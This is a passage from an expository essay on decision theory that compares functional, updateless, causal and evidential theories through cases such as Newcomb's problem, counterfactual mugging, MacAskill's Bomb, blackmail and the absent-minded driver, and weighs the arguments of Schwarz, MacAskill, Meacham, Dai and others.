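Dai's answer was to count logical consequences. Yudkowsky was working on the same idea, and six days after Dai's post he published *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009). Its one-sentence summary is that an agent should choose as though she controlled the logical output of an abstract computation. Yudkowsky and Soares later developed this approach into *functional decision theory* (FDT). An FDT agent treats her decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would lead to the best outcome.

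The central notion of functional decision theory (FDT) is *subjunctive dependence*. Two calculators both show 7336 when someone enters 6288 + 1048. Neither influences the other, but both displays depend on the same sum. In the same way, an accurate predictor models the agent's decision function, so the forecast and the agent's act both depend on what that function returns. In Newcomb's problem, an agent who follows FDT imagines her function returning "one box" and supposes that the forecast changes to match, so she takes one box.

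Not every correlation works like this. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss the smoking lesion, a standard case against EDT. An agent values smoking at $1,000 and not dying of cancer at $1,000,000. In her world smoking does not cause cancer, but a lesion that makes people love smoking also gives lung cancer to 99% of those who have it. A simple follower of EDT does not smoke, because she would take smoking as evidence that she has the lesion. A follower of FDT smokes, because the lesion does not contain a model of her decision, so whether she has it does not depend on what her decision function returns.

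They support the distinction with an earlier argument of Yudkowsky's. An agent who follows CDT would accept a commitment to take one box if it took effect before the prediction, because it would cause the predictor to fill the box. She would refuse a commitment not to smoke, even one that took effect before any cancer spread, because it would do nothing for her health. So even CDT treats Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion differently when the agent can commit early enough, although the two problems look alike.

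The difficulty is in supposing that the function returns something else. If a function returns "one box" on a given input, it does so by logical necessity, just as 6288 and 1048 must add up to 7336. To consider a different output, the agent has to reason about what would be true if a mathematical falsehood held. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no satisfactory account of such reasoning exists and call this the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT. They reply that mathematicians reason sensibly about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were true or false, even though one of the two must be impossible, and that people are fairly good at thinking about how others predict them. This makes it plausible that a method exists, but without one FDT gives no definite answer when it is unclear whether a predictor's reasoning depends on the agent's.

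The paper mostly describes FDT as ranking acts. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a version that ranks policies, though the two versions give the same answer to every problem they discuss. The policy version is very close to UDT, but the two theories may treat logical consequences differently. Yudkowsky and Soares use diagrams like those of causal theorists, with an extra node for the decision function. According to LessWrong, Soares has reported that Dai does not endorse this approach and hopes for one in which the agent conditions on her choice, as in EDT, using probabilities that also cover logical facts.

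According to Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), the theory counts a pattern of behaviour as rational if it is good for the agent who has it. When both boxes are transparent, agents who take only the full box nearly always leave with a million dollars. Schwarz still considers it irrational to leave the $1,000, because an agent who sees both boxes is guaranteed $1,000 more if she takes both.

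### Whether to update, and how choices connect to outcomes

These theories answer two separate questions. The first is whether the agent should update before she chooses or rank policies under her prior. The second is whether she should judge a choice by its causal effects, by what it is evidence for, or by what follows logically from it. Soares and Fallenstein also separate these questions, describing UDT as combining the ranking of policies with the evaluation of choices by their logical consequences.

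Yudkowsky and Soares describe a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and her psychological twin, who reasons exactly as she does in another room. If both cooperate, each receives $1,000,000, and if both defect, each receives $1,000. A lone defector receives $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Neither observes anything before choosing, so a policy is just an act and updating makes no difference. The case therefore isolates the question of how choices connect to outcomes. A follower of CDT defects because her choice has no effect on her twin's. A follower of EDT cooperates because her cooperation is evidence of her twin's. A follower of FDT also cooperates, because the same function determines both choices.

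Combining the answers to both questions gives six possible theories. The table shows what each implies in the twin case and in counterfactual mugging.

| Connection between choice and outcome | Update, then rank acts | Rank policies under the prior |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | CDT: defect, refuse Omega | Updateless CDT: defect, pay Omega if the prior standpoint comes before its forecast |
| Evidential | EDT: cooperate, refuse Omega | Updateless EDT: cooperate, pay Omega |
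| Logical | Timeless decision theory: cooperate, refuse Omega | FDT with policies: cooperate, pay Omega |

The condition in the top right cell comes from LessWrong's account of how Omega makes its forecast. Suppose Omega scans the agent and later runs the scan as a simulation. A follower of CDT would commit to paying before the scan, because her commitment would cause the simulated agent to pay. Between the scan and the announcement of the result, she would refuse, although she does not yet know how the coin landed. A follower of EDT would commit at any time before she learned the result. So an agent who refuses to update but counts only causal effects still gets different answers depending on which earlier time she reasons from. Soares and Fallenstein find the same weakness in blackmail. An updateless follower of CDT still gives in to a blackmailer who forecasts her behaviour from a copy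 of her original program, because she treats that copy as causally separate from herself.

Ranking policies can also correct a mistake that looks like a fault in evidential reasoning. In a problem that *UDT1.01* calls XOR Blackmail, a house has a 1% chance of termites, which would cost $10,000 to fix. An accurate and honest predictor sends the owner a letter if exactly one of two things is true: the house has termites, or the owner will respond to the letter by sending $100. An owner who follows EDT and receives the letter reasons that she has no termites if she pays and has them if she refuses, so she pays.

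Under her prior, a policy of paying means that she receives the letter whenever the house is sound, which is 99% of the time. This policy costs her $199 on average, $99 for the letters and $100 for the termites. A policy of refusing costs only the $100 for the termites. An evidential agent who ranks policies therefore refuses, as a follower of CDT does. But ranking policies does not help her with the smoking lesion, where she has no observation to set aside. If smoking raises her probability of cancer by more than a tenth of a percentage point, the evidence outweighs the $1,000 benefit and she still gives up smoking.

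An agent can rank policies without being updateless. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes a learning agent that keeps a list of candidate policies. At each step it calculates each policy's expected reward in the worst environment it considers possible, and acts on the policy with the highest figure. The environment may respond to the policy itself, as in Newcomb's problem. But the agent updates its beliefs after every observation and uses the new beliefs to rank the policies at the next step. Whether an agent of this general kind would pay Omega depends on whether its updated beliefs still give any weight to the branch that did not occur.

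Someone can therefore accept one part of UDT without the other. Someone who finds it absurd to pay Omega can keep updating and still cooperate with her twin, as a follower of timeless decision theory does. A causal theorist can defect against her twin and still think that agents should stick to the policy they would have chosen at the start. The objection that paying Omega throws away $100 applies to every view in the right-hand column of the table. So does the objection from a case called Bomb, in which the best policy has the agent choose her own death.

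## Does the earlier standpoint keep its authority once the facts are in?

By following the policy that looked best in advance, an updateless agent pays $100 in counterfactual mugging and dies in Bomb, a case the philosopher William MacAskill published in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019).

### The bomb in the left box

An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box holds a live bomb, and if she takes it she will slowly burn to death. The right box is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent to forecast her choice. If the predictor forecast that the agent would take the right box, she put a bomb in the left box, and if she forecast the left box, she put nothing there. She makes one mistake in a trillion trillion forecasts. The predictor left a note explaining that she forecast the right box and therefore planted the bomb. The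 agent is happy with her life, is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor, so she has no reputation to protect.

MacAskill doesn't specify what the simulated agent saw, and Wei Dai pointed out in a comment that this matters. If the simulated agent saw an empty left box, the forecast didn't depend on what the agent would do on seeing a bomb, so she should take the right box under UDT too. Suppose, then, that the simulated agent saw a bomb and the same note.

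Let D be the sum of money whose loss the agent would consider as bad as burning to death. She compares two policies, and under both she takes the left box if she finds it empty.

| Policy on seeing the bomb | Forecast correct | Forecast wrong (1 in 10^24) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take left | Left box is empty, costs nothing | Left box has the bomb, costs D | D/10^24 |
| Take right | Left box has the bomb, costs $100 | Left box is empty, costs nothing | Just under $100 |

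Taking the left box is the better policy if D is less than about 10^26 dollars. Nobody has that much money, so an easier question is whether she would accept a one in 10^24 chance of burning to death to save $100. Most people accept much larger risks for less, for example by driving across town to a cheaper shop. If she sets D at $1 billion, the policy of taking the left box costs her a quadrillionth of a dollar on average.

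An updateless agent with ordinary attitudes to risk will therefore take the left box, even though she sees the bomb and believes the note. FDT also recommends the left box. Followers of CDT and EDT pay $100 to take the right box and survive.

The result depends heavily on the predictor's record. If she made one mistake in a million forecasts, taking the left box would be the better policy only for an agent whose D was below about $100 million. The policy also applies whenever the agent sees such a bomb and note, including when a prankster left both without forecasting anything. If D is $1 billion, taking the right box is the better policy once the prior probability of a prankster exceeds one in ten million. UDT is therefore unlikely to require anyone to burn herself in a situation that might really arise. But MacAskill stipulates that the agent has no such doubts, and in that case UDT does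 require her to take the left box.

### Why the facts might override the plan

MacAskill argues that the updateless choice in Bomb violates a principle he calls *Guaranteed Payoffs*, which says that an agent who is certain what state the world is in and what each act will bring her should choose the act with the highest utility. Expected utility is a tool for dealing with uncertainty, and she has none. One could object that a careful reasoner is never completely certain of any empirical fact. MacAskill replies that an agent is certain of whatever counts as her evidence, and that a similar principle could cover near-certainty.

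The principle also applies to cases where many people's intuitions go against it. Parfit's hitchhiker, once in the city, knows what paying and not paying will bring her, so under Guaranteed Payoffs she should keep the $1,000. Anyone who thinks she should pay has already rejected the principle. For such a person, Bomb can show how bad the consequences of rejecting it may be, but it can't show that the principle is true.

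Schwarz uses a less gruesome example in *On Functional Decision Theory*. A man has done something that would ruin him if it became public, and a blackmailer offers to keep quiet for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay. Under FDT, the man should refuse, because people who would refuse rarely receive such threats. Schwarz calls this advice insane, because the man has already received the threat and can no longer choose to avoid it.

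The better policy again depends on the figures. Suppose ruin would cost the man $100,000, and the blackmailer threatens everyone who would pay, plus a small fraction of those who would refuse. A policy of paying costs $1. A policy of refusing costs $100,000 times that fraction, so it is better only if the blackmailer threatens fewer than one in 100,000 of those who would refuse. In 2022 a reader commented more generally on Schwarz's post that an agent following FDT pays a fallible blackmailer whose demand is small enough. Schwarz agreed that the agent may pay, but correctly answered that it would refuse even $1 to a sufficiently reliable blackmailer. His example and MacAskill's both require a predictor far more accurate than any that people have met, which is some reason to be cautious about intuitions in either case.

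Schwarz thinks it would be insane to refuse to pay, while Yudkowsky and Soares think it would be irrational to pay. He accepts that neither side can prove its judgement from premises the other shares, and he does not claim to have refuted FDT by this argument.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Defenders of the earlier standpoint appeal to results. Their argument began as a challenge to CDT, which the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper phrased as "if you're so smart, why ain't you rich?" In Newcomb's problem, followers of CDT usually end up much poorer than people who take one box.

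The standard reply is that the predictor rewards people for being irrational. If someone gives fortunes to those she expects to choose badly, those who choose badly will be rich, but their wealth is no reason to think they chose well. Meacham finds the reply consistent but unsatisfying. A causal theorist would classify the act she rejects as irrational anyway, and her opponent will answer that if an act reliably attracts a reward, it is rational.

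Gibbard and Harper also countered with the version in which both boxes are transparent. Followers of EDT take both boxes in that version, just as followers of CDT do, and usually find the large one empty. Anyone who uses the argument from riches to support EDT in the original problem must therefore explain why it doesn't count against EDT in this one. It doesn't count against updateless decision theory, because an updateless agent does well in both versions.

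Schwarz denies that the argument favours even her. How well a type of agent does, he says, depends on what one measures. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the two obvious measures give opposite answers:

| Type of agent | Average over everyone who plays | Result for those who see both boxes full |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes both boxes | $11,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Always leaves the $1,000 | $990,000 | $1,000,000 |

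In a later comment, Schwarz said he prefers to ask which theory gives better results across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how the agent came to face them. That test favours the second column and CDT. He added that he could not prove that this test is better.

Meacham gives a more exact account of why the argument has force. It counts against a decision rule if an ideally rational agent who follows it can expect, before she faces a problem, that one act will generally leave people richer, yet will choose the other act when the time comes. On this account, her own earlier expectations favoured the act she later rejects, so she isn't just envying people who got luckier boxes. The argument loses its force if she never had such expectations. For example, an agent who came into existence already certain of the contents of both boxes would never have expected to get rich by leaving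 the $1,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the argument by asking which theory a parent would want a beloved daughter to follow. They say it would be strange to hide textbooks on the correct theory of rationality from her for fear that she would believe them and do worse. MacAskill replies that the answer depends on what the parent knows. If he doesn't know what a long-dead predictor put in the boxes, he hopes that his daughter follows EDT or FDT. If he has looked inside and she hasn't, he hopes that she follows CDT, since she will then take everything in them. The parent's wish changes when he learns the facts, so the example leaves open whether we should judge from the standpoint before or after the facts are known.

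### Which probabilities define the problem

Abram Demski, who works on UDT, answered MacAskill in a comment below the critique. In his view, "UDT gets the most utility" means precisely that it gets the highest expected utility under its own prior. He adds that whoever poses a decision problem should be able to describe a process that predictably puts agents into it, and that we should judge agents by how they do in that process as a whole. The description of Bomb includes an error rate of one in 10^24, so it implies a process in which nearly all agents who would take the left box find it empty and pay nothing.

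Demski concedes that this changes the problem in a sense, because MacAskill described it from the point of view of someone already looking at the bomb. For a defender of Guaranteed Payoffs, Demski has then conceded the main point. The agent wants to know what to do about this bomb, and it doesn't help her that most agents do well under the same process. But losing a good bet doesn't show that the bet was bad, and Demski can say the same of the agent who burns. The comparison is imperfect, since a gambler can't withdraw her stake after seeing the dice, whereas the agent can still take the box on the right after seeing the bomb.

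MacAskill thinks that judging by the prior gives absurd results in everyday life. Suppose a woman expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, then tasted both and found that she prefers hummus. He says that, judged by her prior, she should still choose avocado. As Demski points out, this objection fails because she is ranking policies. If she had thought it 70% likely that she would prefer avocado, always choosing avocado would get her the sandwich she prefers 70% of the time, and choosing whichever she turned out to prefer would do so every time. The second policy is better under the prior, and following it means eating the hummus.

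### Rules that recommend a different rule

The argument from riches compares agents with one another. A related argument relies on Meacham's test of whether a rule recommends itself. The idea goes back to the philosopher Brian Skyrms, who observed in 1982 that choosing a rule for a series of decisions is itself a decision.

EDT fails the test with the transparent boxes. Before she sees them, a follower of EDT would rather be an agent who leaves the $1,000, because the average in the table is much higher for that type. Once she sees two full boxes, she takes both. She had already allowed for everything she has learned, and she has not forgotten anything or acted from weakness of will.

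Meacham regards a decision rule's failure to recommend itself as a reason to look for another rule, but not as a refutation. A causal or evidential theorist can treat the failure as harmless. The father who took a drug to make himself immune to a robber's threats had good reason to become irrational for a while, but that doesn't make what he did under its influence rational. On this view, EDT can recommend becoming an agent who leaves the $1,000 and still be right that taking it is rational. The drawback of this reply is that the theorist has to say a perfectly clear-headed agent should regret being clear-headed, whereas the father needed the drug to make him act against his judgement.

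Meacham also considers the most natural complaint against ranking strategies by initial credences, which is that an agent should do what seems reasonable given her current credences. He thinks the complaint is hard to turn into an argument. If "reasonable" means maximizing expected utility by current credences, anyone who makes the complaint is assuming that standard decision theory is right, which is the point in dispute. If it means following the correct rule, and cohesive decision theory is that rule, an agent who follows it is already doing what is reasonable given her current credences.

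This works as a defence but gives no positive reason to prefer the earlier credences. For that, Meacham turns to particular cases, and says we have reason to accept a version of his theory to the extent that its verdicts are intuitively correct. By this standard, he must count Bomb against an evidential version of cohesive decision theory, since it also tells the agent to take the left box. His paper appeared nine years before MacAskill's critique and doesn't discuss Bomb, but he admits that the theory has counterintuitive consequences, such as leaving the $1,000 in the transparent boxes.

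### Objections to how FDT understands predictors

Much of MacAskill's critique concerns the other half of FDT, the idea that a forecast depends on an agent's choice when the predictor models her decision function. But a predictor may use cruder methods. Suppose Scots tend to take one box in Newcomb's problem and the English tend to take both. A predictor who knows only where people come from will do better than chance without modelling anyone's reasoning. On the most natural reading, FDT treats the link between choice and prediction here as mere correlation and recommends taking both boxes, even though the case for taking one box never seemed to depend on the predictor's method.

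MacAskill also argues that FDT draws a sharp line where none exists. Suppose a physical condition makes people inclined to take one box and also, by some blind mechanism, causes money to appear in the box. Under FDT, the agent should take both boxes. If a person instead inspects the condition and puts the money in herself, FDT presumably implies that the agent should take only one. A series of intermediate cases connects these two, and in each the mechanism understands slightly more of what it is doing. Somewhere in the series, a tiny change must reverse FDT's recommendation.

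His third objection is that no fact settles whether two physical systems run the same procedure. He describes a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign whenever an ordinary one doesn't, and omits it whenever an ordinary one shows it. The two machines compute different things if the minus sign has its usual meaning abroad, but they compute the same thing in different notation if foreigners use the sign to mark positive numbers. Whether a predictor ran the agent's own procedure would likewise depend on how one chose to interpret the predictor's output.

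Schwarz adds a case he calls Procreation. A man knows that having children would make his life miserable. He has reason to believe his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had advised against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist in misery than not at all. FDT therefore tells him to have children and be miserable, even though he already exists. One reader objected that the father's choice can't have been the same unless the father's own existence also depended on it, and so on back through the generations. Schwarz replied that the man only needs reason to believe the choices were the same.

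MacAskill's three objections are serious for FDT, but they have little bearing on the dispute about earlier standpoints. An evidential agent who ranks policies takes account of every reliable forecast, whatever its method, so she needs no theory of when two systems run the same procedure, yet she still takes the left box in Bomb. MacAskill also thinks that further work might solve the problems he raises, but that any resulting version of FDT would still violate Guaranteed Payoffs.

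### Separate verdicts on acts and commitments

Several writers have suggested that the two sides are answering different questions. MacAskill proposes judging acts, characters and rules separately, each by its own expected effects. The right act in a prisoner's dilemma may then be to defect, even though the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates, because others can often tell what sort of person they are dealing with. He compares this with chess, where checkmate decides who wins but players do better by following rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out too early. He suspects that FDT is a theory of which procedure to follow and has been mistakenly treated as a rival to CDT and EDT. He thinks it is wrong even as a theory of procedures, because nobody could carry out its calculations all day and the best procedure for a real person would be a collection of rough habits.

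Elias Schmied develops a similar idea in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 8 July 2026. He says everyone agrees that a person who could bind herself in advance to refuse a blackmailer should do so. She could go further and commit herself, once and for all, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. This "great commitment" would lead her to act in accordance with FDT without having to believe that doing so is rational. Schmied would use "decision theory" for the study of which acts are rational, and "commitment theory" for the study of how to make one's later self act irrationally when this is beneficial. In his retelling of Bomb, the agent takes the left box out of loyalty to her past self.

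This makes the behaviour easier to understand, and it may be the best description of what a real person who pays Omega is doing. But it has three weaknesses as a way of ending the dispute. First, some agents never made the commitment. UDT still recommends that they take the left box, since its recommendations don't depend on what anyone resolved earlier, but on Schmied's account they have nothing to be loyal to.

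Timing is another problem, because the predictor in Bomb is long dead. An agent who judges commitments by their causal effects therefore has no reason to make one today that covers this case. Schmied thinks this gap hardly matters for human beings, because nobody has been forecasting them in enough detail before they commit. That is probably true of actual people, but in Bomb, by stipulation, a predictor simulated the agent.

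Finally, the agent standing in front of the boxes has to take one. If her commitment has left her physically or psychologically unable to take the right-hand box, she has no choice to make. If she can still take either, MacAskill tells her to take the right-hand box and a defender of UDT tells her to take the left. These are conflicting answers to the same question, and calling one "rational" and the other "committed" doesn't tell her which to follow.

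Schmied, too, presents the reframing as a starting point for discussion in his sequence of posts *Decision theory and metaphysics*. He argues there that the full view makes sense only with further claims about metaphysics.

Schwarz suggests getting the benefits another way, by changing what the agent wants. A man proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in will refuse a blackmailer even if he follows CDT. If Schwarz were designing an agent to succeed in a world like ours, he would make it follow CDT and care about others. This agent would still take both transparent boxes, but he thinks such situations practically never arise. His proposal is sensible for designing agents, but it doesn't address an agent whose values are already fixed and who lacks such pride.

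### Caring only about oneself, here

Dai's comment on Bomb also includes an explanation of why people disagree. Suppose again that the predictor's simulation saw a bomb. An agent who sees a bomb can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulation. If she is selfish in the ordinary way, she may reason that if she is the simulation, she has nothing at stake, because she will vanish as soon as she chooses. If she is real, the left box will burn her. On this reasoning, she should take the right box.

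UDT can't represent this reasoning. Its utility function assigns values to whole histories of the world, and a history doesn't mark anyone in it as "me". The agent must therefore care about what happens to the real person even if she herself is the simulation. Dai concludes that a version of the Bomb argument succeeds against UDT as a theory for human beings, who plausibly have such self-centred values. He thinks it doesn't count against UDT as a design for AI, since it wouldn't make sense to give an AI such values.

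The diagnosis also applies to cases without simulations, if we think of an agent who cares only about herself in the branch she is in. Take counterfactual mugging after the coin has landed tails. Let w be the weight she gives to what would have happened on heads, compared with a weight of 1 for what happens on tails. She should pay if

```
0.5 × w × 10,000  >  0.5 × 100
```

which holds whenever w is above 0.01. With w equal to 1 she reasons as UDT does, and with w equal to 0 she refuses. An agent who updates also refuses, because she has set the probability of heads to 0. Probability and weight are multiplied together in the sum, so nobody can tell from her refusal whether she has updated or has simply stopped caring about the other branch.

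This helps explain why neither side finds the other's reasons persuasive. To someone who cares only about this branch, the $10,000 on heads is worth nothing, however good the policy looked in advance. But on this account she resembles Strotz's saver, whose preferences also shift over time. She gave both branches full weight before the toss and gives one of them none afterward, so she would have wanted to bind herself beforehand. Another reader made the same point to Dai about Bomb, where even a selfish agent would want to commit to the left box before opening her eyes. Dai agreed, but thought she could still defend taking the right box if she had not committed. He was unsure how to answer her unless someone could show that her values were mistaken.

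### What could settle the dispute

No experiment could settle whether the earlier standpoint keeps its authority. If ten thousand people of each type played the transparent-box game, both sides would predict the same payments to every group, but they would still disagree about which payments to compare.

Schwarz would like to see FDT derived from simpler conditions on an agent's preferences, as standard expected utility theory has been, or at least a list of the conditions that FDT's followers reject. This would show more clearly what each side is committed to. It would settle the matter only if one of the rejected conditions turned out to be one that everybody accepts, and the most obvious candidate, Guaranteed Payoffs, is already in dispute.

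That leaves judgements about cases, and neither side can keep all the ones that seem attractive. An agent who follows Guaranteed Payoffs avoids burning in Bomb but is left in the desert as the hitchhiker, while an agent who follows UDT gets the opposite result in each case.

Gauthier's test for assurances, applied to an agent's disposition to follow a course, suggests a position between them. The hitchhiker who pays is alive and $1,000 poorer, but without the disposition to pay she would probably be dead, so she should pay. In Bomb, taking the left box would leave the agent dead instead of $100 poorer, so she should take the right box. In counterfactual mugging, paying leaves the agent $100 worse off than if she had never been disposed to pay, so she should refuse.

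Many people would find this set of verdicts appealing, but an agent who ranked policies in advance would not choose it, because it loses her an expected $4,950 in the mugging and nearly $100 in Bomb. An agent who looks only at what is still open to her would also reject it, because it makes the hitchhiker pay for a rescue that has already happened. Anyone who adopts it has to explain why an earlier standpoint should bind an agent only when she has already profited from it.

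## Is updating the culprit? Forgetful agents and imprecise beliefs

In cases such as counterfactual mugging, agents who follow CDT or EDT update and refuse to pay, while agents who follow UDT pay. Updating therefore seems to keep an agent from following the best policy. But these cases all involve a predictor, so the problem may instead be how the agent reasons about predictors. Agents who forget where they have been and agents who have no single prior can also miss the best ex ante policy, even though nobody predicts what they will do.

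### The absent-minded driver

The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced the standard example of forgetting in 1997. A man is driving home on a highway with two exits. The first leads to a frightening road, which is worth 0 to him, and the second leads home, which is worth 4. If he passes both, he ends up at a motel, which is worth 1. The exits look alike, and when he sees one he can't remember whether he has already passed another.

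```
EXIT 1 -- leave --> frightening road   0
  |
  | continue
  |
EXIT 2 -- leave --> home               4
  |
  | continue
  |
motel                                  1
```

He can't follow a plan to pass the first exit and leave at the second, because he can't tell them apart. He can always leave, which is worth 0, or always continue, which is worth 1. He does better by letting a random device decide. If he continues with probability p at each exit he sees, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so the policy is worth

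```
V(p)  =  4p(1 - p) + p²  =  4p - 3p²
```

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. An updateless driver works this out, uses the device and never needs to ask which exit he is at.

A driver who does ask may change his mind. Over 300 trips with p = 2/3, he would see the first exit 300 times and the second 200 times, so on seeing an exit he believes with probability 0.6 that it is the first. Suppose he now reconsiders, and assumes that a new probability q will apply at this exit and at any exit still ahead. If he is at the first exit, q is worth 4q − 3q², and if he is at the second, it is worth 4 − 3q. His expected utility is

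```
0.6 × (4q - 3q²) + 0.4 × (4 - 3q)  =  1.6 + 1.2q - 1.8q²
```

Keeping q at 2/3 is worth 1.6, but lowering it to 1/3 is worth 1.8. So he wants to abandon his plan, although he knew before setting out that he would see an exit and reason this way. Milano and Perea (2024), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, describe the temptation as one to leave for certain, but that would also be worth 1.6, the same as keeping to the plan.

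If he lowered q to 1/3, he would reach the second exit less often and would have to revise his beliefs again. He stops wanting to change only when p is 4/9, which is worth about 1.19 per trip, less than the 4/3 he gave up.

This driver assumes that his new choice will determine what he does at the exit ahead but not what he did at an exit he may already have passed, even though he would have reasoned exactly the same way there. Followers of CDT and EDT would each object to a different half of that assumption.

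### Matching beliefs to a decision theory

A follower of CDT considers only the exit in front of him and takes his behaviour at the other as given. Suppose he expects to continue there with probability 2/3. Continuing is then worth 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2 at the first exit and 1 at the second. He believes with probability 0.6 that he is at the first exit, so continuing is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6 overall, and leaving is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. He is indifferent, so he has no reason to overrule the device.

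Decision theorists call a policy *ratifiable* if an agent who expects to follow it has no causal reason to depart from it. According to Milano and Perea, the game theorist Robert Aumann and his colleagues argued in 1997 that ratifiability is the right test of consistency here, and that adopting it removes the paradox.

A follower of EDT treats his choice of p as evidence that he uses the same p at both exits. He therefore compares whole policies, but he weights the possible trips by what he believes at the exit. A trip that ends at home or at the motel includes two sightings of an exit, while a trip that ends on the frightening road includes one. If he weights trips by sightings, p is worth (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p) to him. This value is highest when p is about 0.53, but that policy is worth only 1.28 per trip. It maximises his average payoff per exit seen, although he wanted a high average payoff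 per trip.

Both of these drivers use *thirding*, which gives each position a probability proportional to how often the agent expects to occupy it. The name comes from the Sleeping Beauty problem, a puzzle about an agent who loses her memory between awakenings. The rival rule, *halfing*, keeps the probability of each possible trip as it was before the driver set out and divides it equally among the exits he sees on that trip. With p = 2/3, a halfer assigns probability 2/3 to being at the first exit.

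The next table shows the policy that each combination supports and what it is worth before the trip.

| | Thirding | Halfing |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | p = 0.67, worth 1.33 | p ≈ 0.74, worth 1.32 |
| EDT | p ≈ 0.53, worth 1.28 | p = 0.67, worth 1.33 |

Two of the four combinations, CDT with thirding and EDT with halving, recover the best policy. A follower of CDT evaluates one exit at a time, so he needs to count each exit as a separate occasion for choice, which thirding does. A follower of EDT already takes account of both exits when he picks p, so thirding, which gives double weight to trips with two exits, makes him count them twice.

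The causal thirder does update. Before setting out, he gave himself a 2/3 chance of avoiding the frightening road, and when he sees an exit he raises it to 0.8. He still keeps to the plan, so a forgetful agent can update without abandoning the best policy.

### Betting against the driver

Milano and Perea defend the answer of 0.53. They divide the evening into two periods and distinguish six possibilities, one for each destination in each period. Seeing an exit rules out only the possibility that it is the second period and the driver is already on the frightening road. They conclude that the driver has learned something new, and that conditioning on it gives the thirder's beliefs.

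They support this by proving a result about bets, some offered before the trip and others at every exit. A driver is protected from a guaranteed loss on these bets only if his beliefs follow the thirder's rule. One example is a halfer who plans to continue with probability 2/3, where "safe" means ending up at home or the motel.

| | Safe | Frightening road |
|---|---|---|
| Bet before the trip | +5 | −8 |
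| Bet at each exit | −3 | +7 |
| Total | 5 − 3 − 3 = −1 | −8 + 7 = −1 |

The halfer gives a safe arrival a probability of 2/3 both times, so each bet looks favourable when he accepts it, and he loses 1 wherever he ends up.

The result is correct, but it assumes that the driver judges each roadside bet as if it were the only one. A halfer who follows EDT would decline, because he would see that accepting at one exit means accepting at both, and that he would then lose 6 on a safe arrival. A thirder who reasons evidentially about bets is at risk instead. Before the trip, he would accept a bet that loses 6 on a safe arrival and wins 13 otherwise. At each exit, he would accept one that wins 2 on a safe arrival and loses 14 otherwise. Together, these bets lose him 2 if he arrives safely and 1 if he doesn't.

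So the betting argument favours thirding for a driver who considers the effects of one choice at a time. That driver should continue with probability 2/3. Milano and Perea get 0.53 by assuming that a single choice of p, the probability of continuing, applies at both exits, but their driver doesn't treat his bets that way.

They also offer a version of the story with no conflict, in which being absent-minded at an exit means driving past without noticing it. Suppose the driver thinks there is a 30% chance that he will miss only the first exit and a 10% chance that he will miss both. Planning to leave at any exit he notices is worth 0.3 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.3, and planning to continue is worth 1. When he notices an exit, he learns that he has not missed both, and leaving is now worth 0.3 × 4/0.9 = 1.33, so he keeps to his plan. Ordinary conditioning works here because nothing he decides affects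 which exits he misses. But this version replaces a lapse of memory with a lapse of attention, so it doesn't resolve the original problem.

### Keeping track of one's own position

The driver's case raises a more general question about how to update beliefs about where or when one is. Conditioning works for news about the world but not for the passage of time, because it never lowers a probability of 1. Someone who is certain at nine o'clock that it is nine should be certain an hour later that it is ten, and conditioning can't produce that change.

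In *Dynamic rationality*, a short 2025 note, Schwarz calls conditioning clearly inadequate for such beliefs. He and Meacham had independently arrived at the same replacement rule years earlier. Schwarz says that, under the usual idealisations, following this rule is the only way to maximise the expected accuracy of one's beliefs and the only way to be safe from a series of bets that guarantees a loss.

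Schwarz doubts that he has convinced anyone. He thinks most philosophers reject every rule that ties present beliefs to past ones, and believe instead that beliefs should fit the present evidence. Hedden's time-slice view is an example. Schwarz replies that if evidence means present sensory input, people would have to give up most of their beliefs about their surroundings whenever they closed their eyes. He says his opponents must mean something else by evidence, but they rarely explain what.

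Even if Schwarz is right about belief, his rule alone would not determine what the driver should do. Two drivers with the same beliefs at the exit can choose different policies if one follows CDT and the other EDT, as the thirding column of the table shows.

### Treating a prediction as a copy

Causal thirding works for the driver because he faces the same choice twice. It might also work in problems with predictors if an agent could treat a prediction as another place where she makes her choice. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) investigate how far this idea extends.

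They begin with Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor runs a simulation of the agent, who can't tell whether she is the simulation or the real person and gives each a probability of one half. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the opaque box. If she is real, taking one box costs her $1,000. A follower of CDT therefore expects taking one box to be better by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

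If the predictor is right only 75% of the time, the agent can imagine that it tosses a coin to choose between deciding at random whether to fill the box and running a simulation of her. A thirder then thinks she is the simulation with probability 1/3, and a halfer with probability 1/4. Either probability is high enough to make taking one box the better choice.

Cooper and colleagues generalise this to any number of *dependants*, parts of the world, such as predictors or twins, whose behaviour depends on the agent's policy. A dependence function gives each dependant's behaviour for any probabilities the agent might give to her own acts. They prove that, under various conditions on these functions, an ex ante optimal policy is always ratifiable for a CDT agent with suitable beliefs about which dependant she might be.

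| How the dependants respond | How the agent models them | Is the ex ante optimum ratifiable? |
|---|---|---|
| They follow exactly her policy | As copies of her | Yes |
| They respond to a fixed number of samples of her acts | As running that many simulations | Yes |
| Their response is continuous | As running more and more simulations | In the limit |
| Their response is differentiable | By weighting each according to how strongly it responds to small changes in her policy | Yes |
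| Their response can jump | In any reasonable way | Not always |

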